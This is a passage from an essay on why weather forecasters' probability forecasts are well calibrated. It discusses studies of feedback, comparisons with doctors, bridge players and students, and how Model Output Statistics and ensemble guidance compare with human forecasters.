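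We can't tell from these rules how a supervisor in 1970 treated a forecaster with bad scores. But the rules make it less likely that good calibration requires strong personal incentives. The service kept the scores, wanted them to be good and gave occasional awards, which are fairly mild incentives. Their mildness may even have helped. Glenn Brier had worried about forecasters gaming the scoring system, and people have less reason to do that when a bad score can't get them fired.

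### How good the forecasts were

Murphy and Winkler reviewed results from regular forecasting and experiments in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures. In *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), they called the field unique because it had detailed evaluations of very large sets of probability forecasts.

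Every day from November 2008 to October 2010, Bickel and colleagues collected the rain probabilities on the Weather Service's public website for 734 weather stations across the contiguous United States. They compared these 1.4 million forecasts with the rain that fell.

| Season and lead time | Average forecast | Rain observed | Error (points) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day | 20.1% | 21.8% | −1.7 | 0.469 |
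| October–March, 2 days | 18.8% | 21.9% | −3.1 | 0.409 |
| October–March, 3 days | 16.8% | 21.8% | −5.0 | 0.329 |
| April–September, 1 day | 18.9% | 22.0% | −3.0 | 0.358 |
| April–September, 2 days | 17.5% | 21.9% | −4.5 | 0.295 |
| April–September, 3 days | 15.8% | 21.9% | −6.0 | 0.223 |

On average the forecasts were too low in every row, but much of this may come from how the website displayed them. It showed a blank when the chance of rain was 0%, and usually when it was 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero because they thought most readers would do the same. That is a sensible way to judge the forecasts the public received, but it's unfair to a forecaster who had 10% in mind.

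The Philadelphia table gives a rough idea of how much the blanks matter. Replacing every forecast of 10% or less with zero would have lowered the average there by 2.4 points at 12 to 24 hours and by 4.2 points at 36 to 48 hours. Bickel and colleagues found shortfalls of 1.7 and 3.0 points one day ahead, and 3.1 and 4.5 points two days ahead. If forecasters in 2008 gave low probabilities about as often as those in 1963, the blanks could account for most of the error at these ranges.

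They can't account for errors in the middle of the scale, where the website did display the numbers. In the warm season, when one-day-ahead forecasts gave a chance of rain between 40% and 80%, it rained more often than forecast, and adding 5 percentage points to each forecast would have improved them. Bickel and colleagues attribute this partly to the wide steps between published probabilities, since a published 40% may stand for anything from 40% to 50%.

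By their test, most of the individual probabilities were not well calibrated. Among the one-day forecasts for the warm season, only the 10% and 90% forecasts passed, though the 20% and 30% forecasts came close. But the test is strict. A probability passes only if the observed frequency falls within a band that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss by chance 1% of the time. With 10,000 forecasts of 50%, that band extends just 1.3 points on either side, so a forecaster who says 50% when it rains 52% of the time would fail. The test also treats every forecast as independent, although a single storm can wet dozens of stations, so the band should be wider. For most purposes, forecasts within a few points of the observed frequency are very good, and few professions could match them.

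Still, these forecasters were seldom sure that it would rain. When it rained in the warm season, they were about equally likely to have given it any chance between 20% and 60% the day before, and they had very rarely said 90% or 100%. They were better at recognizing dry days. Weather forecasters can be well calibrated without usually knowing what is coming, because much of their calibration consists of admitting when they are unsure.

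### The comparison with doctors

The best-known contrast to the forecasters is still the doctors whose 90% chances of pneumonia came true only about 15% of the time. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of their 1981 study, studied physicians treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the chance of pneumonia, but they gave sensible weight to the presence or absence of each symptom and appeared to use base rates correctly. Their probabilities therefore contained useful information, and relabeling them to match observed frequencies could have corrected much of the exaggeration.

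The contrast may be unfair to the doctors. Missing a case of pneumonia does far more harm than an unnecessary X-ray, which can lead a doctor to give higher probabilities. Exact probabilities may also matter little in practice. Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that most physicians seemed to have a cutoff and treated everyone above it as though they had the disease. The cutoffs varied a lot between physicians. A physician whose cutoff is 10% treats patients at 15% and at 90% the same way, so the physician's daily work doesn't require telling those probabilities apart.

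The patients were also a selected group, and the share with pneumonia depends on who chooses to come to the clinic. A doctor who learned from seriously ill hospital patients could easily overestimate the base rate at a clinic where most people have a bad cough. A forecaster in Philadelphia, by contrast, makes a prediction for every 12-hour period, whether or not rain looks likely, and can look up 20 years of local records.

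Doctors' feedback is also incomplete, because they lose track of some patients and treat others before the diagnosis is certain. Many doctors rarely have to give a numerical probability for a diagnosis, while Weather Service forecasters gave one for rain on every public forecasting shift.

These points make the doctors look less foolish, but they don't make their probabilities any more accurate, and a patient who takes "90%" literally is still badly misinformed. They also weaken the case that the study isolates a single cause, because the two professions differ in the consequences of their errors, the cases they see, the feedback they get and the practice they have had.

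### Causes that arrived together

The same problem arises within the weather service. Philadelphia's forecasters were well calibrated before 1965, so good calibration predates the national program. But they already worked for an organization that used Brier's methods, and the published table combines two years of their forecasts, so we can't tell from it whether they improved with practice. Computer guidance also arrived at almost the same time as the national program. In a memorandum of September 1, 1965, the Weather Bureau told its western offices to expect new centrally prepared guidance around October 1, just as they were to begin their own test of rain probabilities. Because the whole country started together, there was no comparison group of similar offices working without scores or guidance.

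In the winter half of the year, Bickel and colleagues found one-day skill scores ranging from 0.28 in the northern Plains and Rockies to 0.52 in the Southeast. The offices in these regions all belonged to the same service and forecast the same event on the same scale, so local weather probably explains much of the difference. Skill also fell steadily from one day ahead to three, but calibration hardly changed once Bickel and colleagues separated it from resolution. This fits the view that the predictability of the weather limits how well forecasters can separate wet days from dry ones, and that their calibration comes from something else.

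In the St. Louis experiment, 14 forecasters made 771 sets of forecasts, each including the chance of rain at particular gauges and the chance of rain at at least one of 20 gauges around the city. Murphy and Winkler gave them written definitions and repeated these on the answer sheets. The forecasts for single points, which resembled the forecasters' everyday work, were quite reliable, but those for the whole area were considerably too low.

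In 89% of the sets, the forecaster gave the area the same chance of rain as the highest they gave any of five points within it. In another 8%, they gave the area a lower chance than one of those points, which is logically impossible. So the same forecasters, using the same weather maps, were well calibrated about the event they had practiced forecasting but poorly calibrated about a closely related one.

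Years of checking a single gauge could produce this pattern, because a forecaster who sees only that gauge never learns how often it rained elsewhere in the city. But the forecasters may have misunderstood how the two probabilities are related, in which case an hour of instruction might have helped more than years of results. The readings from the full network became available only after the forecasters had finished, so the experiment could not test whether seeing them would have corrected the error.

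## Experiments on whether feedback teaches calibration

One way to test whether feedback made weather forecasters well calibrated is to show some forecasters their scores and see whether they improve. Researchers came close to this in the early 1980s at Zierikzee, in the southwest of the Netherlands. Forecasters there gave probabilities for wind, visibility and rain, and received feedback after the first year. Murphy (1985), in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, compared the two years' forecasts and found that the second year's were better. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, count this as one of two field studies that found calibration feedback effective for weather forecasters.

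It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback, though. By the second year the forecasters had also had a year of practice, and there was no control group that practiced without seeing its scores. The weather may also have changed. Suppose forecasters give strong winds an average chance of 30% in both years, but strong winds occur 20% of the time in the first year and 30% in the second. The forecasters would seem to have stopped overestimating the chance of strong winds, even though only the frequency of those winds had changed. Showing half the forecasters their scores after the first year, and making the other half wait, would have helped separate these explanations. But one weather office has few forecasters to divide, and they would probably have talked to each other.

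### Why a comparison group matters

An experiment on share prices shows that a before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading. In 1991, Önkal and Muradoğlu asked business students at Bilkent University in Turkey to forecast 34 stocks on the Istanbul exchange every week for four weeks. For each stock, a student divided 100% probability among six ranges of price change, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%.

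Sixty-eight students, randomly assigned to three groups, finished the experiment. The first group saw only the closing prices. The second also got back its answer sheets, with the actual price changes marked next to the forecasts. The third got all of this plus performance feedback, which included each student's calibration score, overall score and a comparison of their average probabilities with how often each range had occurred. The table gives the median calibration error, so lower is better. Its bottom row shows the error from giving all six ranges the same probability every week.

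| Feedback | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing prices only | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| Prices and marked answer sheets | 0.088 | 0.373 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| Prices, marked sheets and scores | 0.078 | 0.365 | 0.089 | 0.029 |
| (Same chance for every range) | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.057 |

Every group's calibration got much worse in the second week, just after the students got their first feedback, but the market also behaved very differently that week. Someone who repeated the first week's frequencies as forecasts would have had an error of 0.360, about as bad as the students'. An experiment that ended that week would have made feedback look harmful, while one that ran only from the second week to the fourth would have appeared to show that performance feedback removes more than 90% of miscalibration.

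All three groups improved between the first week and the last, but some of the improvement came from the market. A person who learned nothing and gave every range the same chance each week would have improved by 0.022. The students who saw only prices improved by hardly more, 0.026. The other two groups improved by 0.058 and 0.049, so they probably did learn something. Marked answer sheets seem to have helped calibration as much as scores did, perhaps because students could see from the sheets how often they had been too sure.

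The scores made more difference to overall accuracy. In the last week, the students who received them had a median Brier score of 0.818, against 0.882 for those who saw only prices and 0.891 for those who also had marked sheets. This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all six ranges, so giving each range the same chance always scores 0.833. Only the group that received scores beat that easy standard, and repeating the previous week's frequencies would have done slightly better still, at 0.811. Share prices are hard to predict, so the students could do little to improve except exaggerate less.

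Feedback may also help by teaching people the base rate. The Monkey Cage's *Experimental Analysis* (2012), a blog post, quotes a researcher who randomly assigned 308 people to three groups and had them make weekly predictions, including of the Dow Jones stock index. One group learned how often changes of various sizes had occurred over the previous year, another learned how far off its own predictions had been the week before, and the control group learned neither. People who received either kind of information were 10 to 15% more accurate than the control group. If learning about past changes helps about as much as learning about one's own errors, perhaps feedback on errors works partly by giving people a better idea of what usually happens.

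### How quickly people learn to use the scale

In 1980, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the most intensive laboratory study of performance feedback. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes how it worked. Participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and gave the probability that each answer was right. After each session, they saw a graph of their calibration and discussed it with an experimenter for 5 to 10 minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, and most of the gain came after the first session.

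The later sessions may have added so little partly because people's remaining errors were too small to notice. Suppose someone says 90% on 50 of the 200 questions and is right on 35 of them. A well-calibrated person would have been right on about 45, give or take two, so the error is obvious after one session. Now suppose the person corrects most of it and is right 87% of the time when they say 90%. Over 50 questions, they would get only one or two fewer right than a well-calibrated person, which could easily be bad luck. They would need at least 400 answers at 90% to detect such a small error reliably.

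The Philadelphia trial showed that weather forecasters seldom give high probabilities. It could therefore take them years to learn whether their high probabilities are well calibrated, while someone answering quiz questions can learn this about their own in an afternoon.

In *The effects of feedback and training* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), participants forecast football games, 55 in each of four sessions. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, in a single step between the second and third sessions. Learning only the results of the games helped very little. Participants who received feedback on resolution, meaning how well they had separated likely winners from unlikely ones, did not do much better than those who learned only the results.

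This makes sense if people were mostly learning how to use the probability scale. Participants who received performance feedback switched from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.63, to one-digit ones, such as 0.6. Those given feedback on calibration or resolution also used fewer different probabilities. Anyone can make these changes without learning anything about football. A low resolution score, by contrast, shows forecasters that they can't tell strong teams from weak ones but doesn't show them how to.

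One study, by Sharp and colleagues in 1988, found the opposite: performance feedback improved resolution and left calibration unchanged. Stone and Opel suspect that the study's scoring method produced this result. Participants had to come up with their own answers to general-knowledge questions, and the researchers dropped the questions they left blank, more than a third of the total, which left only a few probabilities per person. Sharp and colleagues had suggested that feedback might have made participants nervous about being evaluated, which could have led them to spread their probabilities over more values. In 1991, Yaniv and colleagues pointed out that using more values raises the resolution score even for someone who knows no more than before. Stone and Opel combined these two points into a plausible explanation, but they did not test it directly.

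### Being less sure and knowing more

Stone and Opel then tried to teach calibration and resolution separately, using the same task for both. They recruited 84 psychology students who knew little about art history and showed them slides of paintings and sculptures. For each slide, students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half of the slides were hard ones that students in an earlier test had often got wrong.

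After 100 slides, the students split into three groups for about 45 minutes. In the first group, each student saw a graph of their own calibration and spent a few minutes with an experimenter, who mostly advised them to be careful with extreme probabilities. The second group heard a half-hour lecture on recognizing the art of each period. The third, a control group, worked on something unrelated. Then everyone judged another 100 slides. Overconfidence in this table is a group's average confidence minus its percentage of correct answers, so a negative number means the students were too unsure.

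| | Calibration feedback | Art lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard slides** | | | |
| Correct answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Resolution | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
| **Easy slides** | | | |
| Correct answers | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
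| Overconfidence (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Resolution | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Brier score | 0.187 → 0.176 | 0.177 → 0.152 | 0.175 → 0.153 |

Calibration feedback made the students less overconfident but no better at telling the periods apart. The lecture made them much better at it, at least on the hard slides, but more overconfident on the easy slides.

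Both lessons seem to have changed students' confidence rather crudely. Adding each group's overconfidence to its percentage of correct answers gives its average confidence. The lecture raised average confidence by about 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones, although accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides and only 7 on the easy ones. Students who had heard the lecture felt they knew the subject about equally well whether or not it had helped them. Calibration feedback lowered average confidence by about 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones. That was too little for the hard slides and slightly too much for the easy ones, as we would expect if students had simply decided to be a bit less sure of everything.

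On the hard slides, students who had attended the art lecture scored better than those who had received calibration feedback, even though the lecture group was overconfident. Someone who said 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The lecture group did better than that, and the feedback group did worse. On the easy slides, the lecture group's score improved from 0.177 to 0.152, but this is little evidence that the lecture helped, because the control group, which was taught nothing, improved almost as much, from 0.175 to 0.153.

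Stone and Opel's experiment gives good evidence that a few minutes of feedback can reduce overconfidence, but weaker evidence that it improves calibration in general. They also measured miscalibration more broadly, counting errors in either direction at each probability. On the hard slides, this measure fell from 0.095 to 0.067 after feedback and hardly changed in the control group, but the difference between the two groups' changes was not statistically significant.

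*Weather Forecasting as a Learning Tool in a Large Service Course* (2013) reports on university students who made regular weather forecasts as part of their course. Their skill eventually leveled off, as that of meteorology majors had in an earlier study. On the quantities that forecasting contests usually ask about, the students did slightly better than a persistence forecast, which assumes that the weather will stay as it is. On more complex questions, about the transport of warm and cold air or about moisture and instability, they did no better than persistence. The instructors introduced a contest with prizes halfway through one semester, but it had mixed effects at best, so a lack of effort may not have been what limited the students.

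### Whether calibration carries over to new questions

In two experiments in the early 1970s, researchers asked National Weather Service forecasters for kinds of forecast that they did not normally make. If years of feedback had taught the forecasters a general habit of judging how sure to be, they should be well calibrated on almost any question about the weather, including these. They should do badly here if they had learned only what to say in one familiar situation.

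In the St. Louis experiment, the forecasters gave reliable chances of rain for single points but much too low a chance of rain somewhere in the area. Winkler and Murphy found that rain fell at the average gauge in 22.7% of the periods and at one or more of the 20 gauges in 33.2%, a difference of 10.5 percentage points. On average, the forecasters gave 22.9% for a point and 24.0% for the area, a difference of only 1.1 points.

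The forecasters also had to predict what share of the 20 gauges would record rain. This task was unfamiliar too, but their forecasts averaged 22.9% and the actual share averaged 22.7%. This close match is weak evidence that they could handle a new kind of question. The expected share always equals the average chance of rain at a point, and in 93% of cases the forecasters gave the same number for both. In three-quarters of cases they gave the same number for every question, a habit that produced the right answer for the share of gauges but the wrong one for the whole area.

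The other experiment is harder to explain away. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) studied four forecasters at the Weather Service's Denver office from August 1972 to March 1973. They had been forecasting for 26 years on average and using probabilities for about six. The public temperature forecast was normally a single number, such as a high of 72°F, but in the experiment the forecasters also had to say how uncertain they were about it.

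Two of them gave ranges that should contain the temperature 50% and 75% of the time. They built up each range in steps:

1. Choose a temperature that the actual high or low is equally likely to fall above or below.
2. Divide everything below that temperature into two equally likely parts.
3. Divide the lower of those parts into two equally likely parts again.
4. Do the same above the middle temperature.

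The two middle quarters make up the 50% range. Cutting off the outermost eighth at each end leaves the 75% range. The forecaster never has to think about what "75%" feels like, because each step only requires judging whether two outcomes are equally likely.

Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45.5% of the time, and the 75% ranges contained it 73.5% of the time. With this many forecasts, chance alone typically shifts the results by about four points, so these are close to what perfectly calibrated forecasters would get. The ranges were also much narrower than ones based on the local climate, so the forecasters weren't reliable merely because they gave wide ranges.

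The other two forecasters chose a middle temperature in the same way but then worked in the opposite direction, giving the probabilities that the actual temperature would fall within ranges 5°F and 9°F wide around it. Their probabilities were considerably too high. They probably didn't know less about the weather, since the typical error in the middle temperature was about 3.8°F for all four forecasters. If such errors follow a bell curve, a 5-degree range should contain the actual temperature only about 40% of the time, and a 9-degree range about 65% of the time. A forecaster who had never counted how often they missed by three degrees or more could easily guess higher.

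One of these two forecasters also guessed too low, by 1.5°F on average, which would have put more temperatures outside the ranges. With only two people using each method, we can't rule out that the difference came from the people rather than the methods. But it seems easier to judge whether two outcomes are equally likely than to put a probability on a range somebody else has chosen.

Nobody seems to have tested whether feedback would have corrected the second pair's errors, but a laboratory study suggests it might. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), people gave ranges for the next values in series of data, along with the probability that each range would contain the true value. They were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback, and not just by hedging.

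Taken together, the St. Louis and Denver results suggest that weather forecasters' calibration carried over to a new question when they could work out the answer from something they had watched happen many times. The Denver forecasters had spent decades comparing their temperature forecasts with the thermometer, which must have given them a sense of how far off they tended to be, and they could use it when dividing temperatures into equally likely parts. The St. Louis forecasters, used to checking a single gauge, had no comparable experience. This is a lot to conclude from 18 people at two offices, but it fits both experiments better than the simpler theories that calibration is a general talent or that it is tied to one exact question.

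### Why it helps when cases resemble one another

Expert bridge players, like weather forecasters, can be well calibrated. In bridge, the side that wins the bidding commits to winning a certain number of tricks. In 1987, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players for the probability that this side would succeed. The experts' probabilities closely matched the results, while amateurs were overconfident. Amateurs also find out within minutes whether the side succeeded, so quick feedback can't be enough on its own to teach calibration. The experts had presumably played far more hands and reviewed them more carefully, though it's also possible that people with good judgment are more likely to become experts.

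Bridge players, like rain forecasters, face nearly the same question thousands of times, in their case with the same 52 cards. A player who keeps failing with a certain kind of hand can use that experience the next time they hold a similar one. In a quiz, someone who is wrong about the length of a river learns nothing that will help with a question about a king, except that they should perhaps have been less sure. So feedback on unrelated questions can teach people how to use the probability scale, but it can hardly teach them which cases are likely.

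This may be why outcome feedback did so little in the football experiment but seems to matter so much for forecasters who have spent decades with the same kind of weather. People can learn from outcomes which signs to look for, but only if they see very many cases that are similar enough. Performance feedback corrects exaggeration, mostly in one sitting if there are enough forecasts to score, but it does not help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The student forecasters' early plateau suggests that learning to make this distinction is slow even with regular practice. Professional forecasters had help, because by the early 1970s they routinely received statistical forecasts before making their own.

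## Computer guidance and what the human forecaster adds

Forecasters can look well calibrated just by copying well-calibrated guidance. American forecasters could have done this nationwide from January 1, 1972, when, according to Glahn in *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting*, the Weather Service issued its first national rain probabilities from a method called Model Output Statistics. Some of the forecasters' good record since then may therefore be due to the guidance.

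### How a computer arrives at a chance of rain

Guidance begins with a physical model. Meteorologists divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and use the latest observations to estimate the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture in each. A computer then applies the equations for how air moves, warms and cools to find the values a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches tomorrow or next week. The computer uses approximate formulas for clouds and other things smaller than a box.

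These models have improved slowly over a long time. Palmer (2017) estimates in *The primacy of doubt* that forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about a day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast is now as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier.

A single run of a physical model produces one forecast, without a probability of rain. The Weather Bureau's statisticians first tried to derive probabilities by studying how observed conditions high in the atmosphere related to the weather at the ground. They then applied those relationships to the conditions the model predicted, as though its predictions were perfect. But the models had biases and made larger errors at longer range. Glahn recalls that the rain probabilities varied as much at long range as at short range, when they should have moved closer to the base rate.

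Model Output Statistics fixes this by comparing the model's past forecasts with the weather that followed. The simplest version is to count how often rain fell when the model predicted 80% humidity, and use that frequency as the chance of rain the next time the model predicts 80%. The full method uses regression to find the best weights for many such predictors at once.

An example shows why the change matters. Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and each point of humidity above average adds 2 percentage points to the chance of rain. If the air really will be 20 points more humid than average, the chance is 60%. But the model makes errors. Call the variance of the true humidity *V* and the variance of the model's errors *E*, and suppose the errors are unrelated to the humidity. A regression on the model's forecasts will then give each predicted point of humidity a weight of

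2 × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

When the errors are as large as the natural variation, the weight is 1, and a prediction of 20 points above average means a 40% chance of rain. When *E* is three times *V*, the weight is 0.5 and the chance is 30%. As the model gets worse, the forecast moves toward the 20% base rate without anyone deciding how cautious to be.

The regression treats a wet period as 1 and a dry period as 0, and picks the weights that minimize the average squared error, which is the Brier score. One calculation over thousands of old cases therefore makes the correction that a human forecaster might spend years making from calibration tables. The regression occasionally produces a chance below 0% or above 100%, which statisticians round to the limit. The correction works only while the physical model stays the same. Glahn wants modelers to rerun each new version on old weather, because otherwise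 the statisticians have no record of its errors to learn from.

Ensembles address a different problem: some days are much harder to predict than others. Forecasting centers run the model perhaps 50 times, with slightly different starting conditions and slightly altered equations. If it rains in 35 of the 50 runs, the estimated chance of rain is 70%. The less stable the weather, the sooner the runs separate. The estimates are well calibrated only if the runs differ from each other about as much as they tend to differ from the real weather, so the alterations have to be the right size. Palmer credits one scheme for adding random variation at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental center, with extending skillful forecasts of tropical rain by about four days.

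### Scoring people and computers on the same days

Guidance also makes human forecasters easier to evaluate. A forecaster's score can improve from one year to the next because the weather was easier to predict, which is one reason the Dutch feedback study was hard to interpret. Comparing the forecaster's score with the score of a computer forecast for the same gauge and the same 12 hours removes much of that problem, because both are for the same weather.

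In the winter of 1972–73, Murphy and Winkler tested how forecasters used the new guidance (*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, 1973). Nine forecasters at Great Falls, Montana, and six at Seattle first looked at everything except the computer's rain probabilities and wrote down their own. Then they looked at the computer's probabilities and gave a final forecast. The observed frequencies in this table come from adding up the published counts, which cover 2,646 forecasts at Great Falls and 946 at Seattle.

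| | Great Falls | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' average before guidance | 19.8% | 34.9% |
| Average guidance | 18.4% | 42.8% |
| Forecasters' average after guidance | 19.8% | 35.1% |
| How often rain or snow fell | 12.1% | 28.3% |
| Average move toward guidance | 18% of the gap | 20% of the gap |
| Better score | Guidance, slightly | Forecasters |

The forecasters hardly changed their forecasts after seeing the computer's guidance. At the average rate of adjustment, someone who had written 30% and then saw 80% from the computer would have moved to 40%. Their scores before and after were almost identical, and Murphy and Winkler thought the guidance might have helped slightly at Great Falls and hurt slightly at Seattle.

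The Seattle forecasters had good reason not to follow the guidance closely. When it gave a chance of 80% or more, rain or snow followed only 54% of the time. The regression method makes probabilities match outcomes in the data used to fit it, but not necessarily in the following winter, and Murphy and Winkler note that the method did not yet deal well with mountains and other local effects. The forecasters also seem to have given the guidance less weight when it deserved less, which at Seattle was when it was wetter than their own forecast. If they had moved 20% of the way toward every computer forecast, their average probability would have risen by 1.6 percentage points. It rose by only 0.2, so they must generally have moved a smaller share of the way when the guidance was wetter.

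The experiment probably understates how much computer guidance influences forecasters in ordinary work, because they saw the guidance only after they had studied everything else and committed to a number. A forecaster who starts a shift by reading the computer's forecast of 80% may never form an independent opinion.

By the 1980s the guidance was much better. Murphy and Brown (1984) compared operational forecasts by people and computers in the United States. People were generally more skillful at forecasting the chance of rain 12 to 24 hours ahead, but the two were about equal at 36 to 48 hours. Temperature forecasts followed a similar pattern. For cloud amount, the computer was better at every range. Human and computer forecasts of all three had improved over the previous decade, the computer forecasts at least as much as the human ones.

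The forecasters could consult the guidance, so a person who copied it every time would have tied with it. A tie at 36 to 48 hours therefore means that human judgment added nothing on average, and on cloud amount people would have done better to copy. Forecasters did beat the guidance at 12 to 24 hours, but part of that lead may come from newer information. A computer run starts from observations that are hours old by the time anyone reads the result, while a forecaster can look at the latest satellite pictures. The advantage of fresh observations fades after a day or so, and commercial forecasters later left their longer-range forecasts largely to machines.

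Murphy and Brown also identified characteristics of the whole forecasting system in meteorology that set it apart from forecasting in other fields, and suggested that those fields might benefit from adopting some of them. Their own comparison of human and computer forecasts depended on that whole system, because the service produced a computer forecast for every period, gave it to the forecasters, kept both forecasts and checked them against the same observations. Few other professions could measure how much their experts add to a formula, because few run a formula alongside the experts every day.

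### Whose skill is it?

All this suggests that the expertise may lie more in the system than in the person. The 1997 study by Stewart and two co-authors, which found high accuracy and close agreement among forecasters, also compared them with computers. The forecasters beat an operational model but only about matched a linear regression. This counts against the idea that forecasters have a subtle feel for the atmosphere that simple arithmetic can't reproduce.

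In 1989, Stewart and a different group of colleagues reported a similar result from an experiment on hail. Meteorologists judged the chance of hail from limited information about each storm. A simple weighted sum of the same information closely reproduced their forecasts and captured most of their skill. It also matched their forecasts more closely than did an expert system, a program designed to follow experts' rules of reasoning.

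This doesn't show that the meteorologists knew nothing. A weighted sum that imitates a person's judgment gets its weights from that person, so it shows only that the judgment was simple. The meteorologists also had limited information, so they had little chance to use anything the formula lacked. A regression fitted directly to outcomes is harder to beat, but someone still has to know which measurements to include. Once those are chosen, the formula has the advantage of consistency.

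There are also two good reasons to think that forecasters' calibration did not come from computer guidance. First, the Philadelphia forecasters were already well calibrated in 1963–65, seven years before Model Output Statistics produced the first national rain probabilities. Physical models were in use by then, but forecasters still had to turn what they knew into percentages. Second, the Seattle forecasters would have been much worse calibrated if they had copied the guidance. Their own rain probabilities were too high by about 7 points on average, while the guidance was too high by more than 14.

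The two parts of forecasting skill seem to have different origins. Forecasters learned to state reasonable probabilities with fairly crude guidance, and sometimes despite it. They also got better at telling wet days from dry ones, especially two or more days ahead, but probably much more because of the computers, since human and computer forecasts improved together and humans were ahead only on the first day. If this is right, a field with poor guidance could still become well calibrated, but its forecasts would stay close to the base rate. This may apply to forecasts of AI, where the closest thing to guidance is extending a trend line.

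### Averages and bad days

Defenders of human forecasters object that average scores are the wrong measure. On most days, they argue, the guidance is nearly right and nobody can improve it much. People want a meteorologist's help on the few days when the computer is badly wrong.

*The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting* compares two imaginary temperature forecasters. The first always moves the computer's forecast 1°F in the right direction. The second copies the computer's forecast when it will be within 10°F of the truth and gives the exact temperature otherwise. When applied to real American computer forecasts from 1993, the first forecaster's changes reduce the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) by 17.4%, and the second's by only 11.1%. But the second forecaster is more useful, because they prevent every serious error, while a change of 1°F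 doesn't affect anyone's plans.

This is a strong argument about how to score forecasters, but it doesn't show that any real forecaster resembles the second one. Showing that requires evidence from difficult cases, and *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977) has some from airport forecasts. Leonard Snellman headed scientific services for the Weather Service's Western Region, and from March to September 1976 his staff compared human forecasts with those from Model Output Statistics at 16 airports. When the cloud base fell below 1,000 feet, low enough to disrupt flying, people had forecast it correctly 28% of the time and the computer 11%. When visibility fell below 3 miles, people had forecast it correctly about a third of the time and the computer 13%.

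The service's official scoring method rated the two sets of forecasts as about equally good. Most hours at an airport have high clouds and good visibility, so the score depends mostly on easy cases, much as Finley's percentage did. Still, a person who forecast low cloud more often would catch more of it even without extra skill, so hit rates need to be compared with false alarms.

Forecasters were still making the same complaint thirty years later. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, by Stuart, Market and colleagues, summarizes a 2004 forum in Seattle on the future of forecasters' jobs, which as many as 200 people attended. Many thought that average errors in forecasts of temperature and the chance of rain probably hid what humans contributed, and that scoring should concentrate on dangerous or unusual weather. One proposal was for meteorologists to work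 more like airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and take over at critical moments.

Human judgment can also make a good forecast worse. Palmer writes that forecasters facing a possible severe storm tend to sound more certain than the ensemble justifies. One cause is a separate, more detailed run of the model, which may show a dramatic event that most of the ensemble does not. Another is pressure from the media for a plain answer. In March 2017 the Weather Service predicted 12 to 18 inches of snow for New York City. About 7 inches fell, and a newspaper asked whether the agency had made its uncertainty clear.

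Forecasters may exaggerate a risk to get people to take precautions, but precautions can be justified without certainty. Suppose closing a subway would cost a transit authority *C* and leaving it open in a blizzard would cost *L*. Closing makes sense whenever the chance of a blizzard is greater than *C*/*L*. If a closure costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $10 million, any chance above 10% justifies closing, so an honest forecast of 20% is enough. If the forecaster announces 90% instead, the blizzard still usually won't come, and the authority may trust the next warning less.

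### Whether forecasters lose the skill

Snellman worried that forecasters would stop practicing their skills. He had seen colleagues come to work, accept the computer's forecast, put it into words and go home without using their training, and he called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was slowly spreading. He asked whether someone who follows the computer until a crisis can be expected to perform well in one, and compared this to sending an athlete into a big game without practice. The same objection applies to the airline pilot proposal. Lance Bosart, a meteorologist and one of Stewart's co-authors in 1997, later gave a similar warning about forecasters who rely on models instead of thinking for themselves and then face highly unusual weather.

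Snellman thought part of the trouble was how managers responded when forecasters departed from the guidance. They usually criticized those who turned out to be wrong but seldom praised those who turned out to be right. This made copying the guidance the safe choice, even for a forecaster who could do better.

From December 1975 his region calculated how much each office's rain probabilities improved on the computer's Brier score, ranked the offices and sent out the results every week. Forecasters had room to improve on the computer guidance, because in the West it was only 25% better than forecasting the base rate. That winter they issued the region's best public rain probabilities to date. Their lead over the guidance in the second and third forecast periods, which reached to about 40 hours ahead, was also the largest on record.

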